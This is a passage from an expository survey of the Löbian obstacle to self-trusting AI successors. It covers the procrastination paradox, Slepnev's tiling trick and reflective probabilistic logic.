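Suppose that the plant must never explode, and that version n of the controller uses Tₙ. It takes an action only if Tₙ proves that the plant will never explode as a result. Otherwise it shuts the plant down, which Tₙ proves to be safe. Version n can justify installing version n + 1 as follows:

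1. From the code, Tₙ proves that version n + 1 will either shut the plant down or take an action that Tₙ₊₁ proves will never lead to an explosion.
2. "This action never leads to an explosion" is a Π1 claim, because for each time t a program can simulate the plant up to t. Tₙ proves that the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true.
3. So Tₙ proves that the plant will never explode, whichever of the two version n + 1 does.

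Version n + 1 can use the same argument to install version n + 2 without having to see its proofs, and so on without limit. Fallenstein gives the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example, assuming that a bounded calculation can decide whether the world survives until time t.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare plans by their total reward, provided rewards in the distant future count for less. Suppose each year brings a reward between 0 and 1, weighted by 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The weights after year 10 add up to 1/1024. Plan A is at least as good as plan B exactly when, for all years s and t, A's weighted total up to year s, plus all the weights after s, is at least B's weighted total up to year t. If A were worse by 0.01, this condition would already fail at s = t = 10. So if a program can calculate the rewards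 exactly, "A is at least as good as B" is a Π1 claim, and the systems Tₙ are strong enough for it.

The repair doesn't cover the claim "A is strictly better than B", because this is a Σ1 claim, which holds when some pair of years reveals the difference. This matters for Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on as before. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine can't prove this about any rewrite, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, the machine might accept a proof of anything, including one that happens to lead it to the best possible action. Carrying on might then be as good as any rewrite.

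### The procrastination paradox

A different kind of goal causes trouble even when no disaster threatens. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *The procrastination paradox* describes an agent whose only goal is that somebody should press a certain button, no matter when. Every day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it, or a successor that follows the same rule, faces the same choice the next day.

Let the agent on day n use the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff system Sₙ. It waits if, within a generous time limit, it finds a proof in Sₙ that the button will be pressed on a later day. Otherwise it presses the button. Sₙ can then reason like this:

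1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it will have found a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that somebody presses the button on a later day.
3. Everything Sₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case somebody does press the button on a later day.
4. Either way, somebody presses the button after today.

This is the proof today's agent was looking for, so the agent waits. Tomorrow's agent finds the corresponding proof in Sₙ₊₁ and waits too. No agent ever presses the button, even though each day there is a valid proof that one will.

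A program can check whether the agent presses the button on a particular day, so "somebody presses the button after today" is a Σ1 claim. Every system in the sequence proves a false claim of this form. The error enters at step 3, where Sₙ accepts a Σ1 claim because Sₙ₊₁ has proved it. Tₙ cannot take this step because it accepts only the Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁.

If the agents use the systems Tₙ, one of them presses the button. Otherwise every agent would have waited because of a false theorem, which is impossible because all these systems are sound. An agent that uses ZFC and builds successors that use ZFC also avoids the paradox, because it can't carry out step 3. It presses the button unless it finds another proof that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that any way of removing the obstacle might bring the paradox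 back.

### Setting a deadline

A comment on the online post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the agents' reasoning to an induction without a first case, because each agent relies on the next to act and none ever has to. The commenter observes that this endless delay can't happen in a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, and doubts that it could occur in real life.

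A countdown solves the problem. A finite calculation can check whether somebody presses the button by day 100, so an agent can rely on a successor's proof that somebody does if the successor's system is consistent. The agent on day 100 can't prove that waiting is safe, because waiting would miss the deadline, so it presses the button if nobody else has. This is the same remedy as asking for a bound on the number of steps when an AI claims that a program halts.

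The deadline has to be a definite date that later agents can't move. If each agent may postpone it, "by the deadline" again means only "eventually", and the paradox returns. A finite universe doesn't provide such a deadline if the agent knows only that the universe will end on some unknown day, because the agent then has no last day to work back from. Even with a known date, it might put off something useful for billions of years. Giving less weight to later rewards removes the incentive to delay, because pressing the button today is then better than pressing it tomorrow. But it changes the goal, and someone who doesn't mind when the button is pressed may not want that.

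### Demanding the proof

The simplest reply to the Löbian obstacle is that the agent should ask to see the proof. If another system has proved C in T, an agent that uses T can check the proof and conclude C from it directly. The agent then needs no reflection principle, because Löb's theorem restricts only what follows from the bare fact that a proof exists. If the other system keeps the proof secret, the agent can in principle search for one itself.

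This works for the AI watching the theorem prover, but it doesn't help an agent that is about to build a successor, because the successor's proofs don't exist yet. The agent could leave its own checker running and require the successor to submit each proof before acting. But to justify this plan today, the agent has to prove that whatever the checker accepts in future will be true, and T cannot prove this about itself.

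### Is the obstacle a confusion about belief?

Some people think the obstacle comes from confusing what an agent proves with what it believes. Anyone who acts on a proof in T already assumes T is sound, and doesn't need T to prove its own soundness. On this view, an agent that accepts its own proofs in T should accept other agents' proofs in T for the same reason, as humans routinely do.

A human can trust theorems proved in a formal system T by believing that T is sound, and so can an AI that uses T and receives theorems from a subordinate. The AI can accept any theorem the subordinate proves in T, whatever else the subordinate believes. But if the belief affects what the AI does, we can write it down as an axiom, and the AI is then using a stronger system, T plus "T is sound". It can trust agents that use T but not agents that use the stronger system, including a copy of itself. If the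 belief covered the stronger system too, that system would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Calling the assumption a belief instead of an axiom doesn't remove this limit, unless somebody describes an agent that uses the belief in some other way.

A related suggestion is to keep one part of the AI fixed. A reader of *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 post inviting people to work on tiling agents, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters if researchers allow a "fixed meta level". The AI could then become very powerful while the learning algorithm that governs it stays the same. In terms of proofs, an unchanging outer program would use the stronger proof system, and everything it supervised would use the weaker one.

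Slepnev (2017), in *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, shows how well this can work in a toy problem. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent has to say what a program returns and supply the code for the next round's agent. It has enough time to find a PA proof of the answer, but not to run the program. It gets a point for each right answer, and also in any round where no sufficiently short PA proof exists. The programs get harder, so the first agent can't work out all the answers in advance.

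Slepnev's agent, A, uses PA plus "PA is consistent". At the start of each round, A ignores the question and searches for a program B that would provably maximize the total score if every copy of A handed its work over to B. A then runs B on the question. The B it finds looks for a PA proof of the answer, gives that answer, and names A as the next agent.

A chooses B before reading the question, so every copy chooses the same B, and PA can prove this. A finite calculation determines what a halting program returns, so if PA is consistent, the answers PA proves are right. A can therefore prove that B will score a point in every round. Each agent appoints an exact copy of itself, and the first agent relies on answers whose proofs it will never see.

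Slepnev thinks this is cheating, although he can't say which rule it breaks. A makes one decision about which program to trust, and every copy repeats it. A commenter suggested replacing "PA is consistent" with "PA is sound", which would also let the agent rely on other kinds of claim. But the commenter warned that no agent could then use the stronger system in ways its predecessor couldn't predict, which might seriously limit self-improvement. Slepnev replied that A could approve small changes, such as removing an inefficiency that doesn't affect its choice of B, and that the next version of the problem should require real improvement.

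For someone designing a series of AI systems, Slepnev's trick is more like sensible engineering than cheating. The designer can choose a familiar formal system such as PA, decide once what to believe about it, and require every AI in the series to prove its answers in that system. This fails only when a later AI needs axioms the designer didn't foresee, and someone ought to examine those axioms anyway.

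### Replacing proof with probability

Christiano's earlier idea was to give up certainty. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces work that Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz had begun at a workshop. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, but a system might still have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives a sentence φ. The group's principle is that whenever a < P(φ) < b, the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

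The strict inequalities let the system handle sentences that would otherwise cause a contradiction, such as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose the system could determine its own probabilities exactly. If it gave the sentence 30%, it could deduce that the sentence was false and should give it 0%. If it gave 29%, it could deduce that the sentence was true and should give it 100%. The system instead gives the sentence a probability of 30% but cannot determine this value exactly. It assigns probability 1 to the value being between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower range around 30%, but only a 30% probability to its being slightly below 30%.

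A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a complete assignment of probabilities exists, but doesn't show how to calculate one. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Fallenstein later found that the approach leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as before.

The probabilities also have a defect similar to that of the unsound systems. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* presents Fallenstein's proof that every assignment of this kind gives all its probability to structures with nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. With the sentence about 30%, for example, the system assigns a 30% chance that the sentence's probability is below 30%, but is certain that any gap is smaller than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. A gap smaller than all of these but greater than zero can exist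 only if there are nonstandard numbers. An agent with such beliefs may be confident that a program halts when it actually runs forever.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't itself obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations. These results concern when an agent would want to preserve its way of making decisions, and they rest on assumptions about how well it can foresee its later choices, so they don't make a halting claim any safer to accept without a proof.

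A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the 2025 theorem's assumption that the agent makes no error about what its future self will judge best. It shows that if the error is at most ε, the final guarantee weakens by no more than ε, so the agent never expects to gain more than ε by changing itself. The guarantee becomes exact only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and does so for all possible changes together, including ones that would alter what the agent observes.
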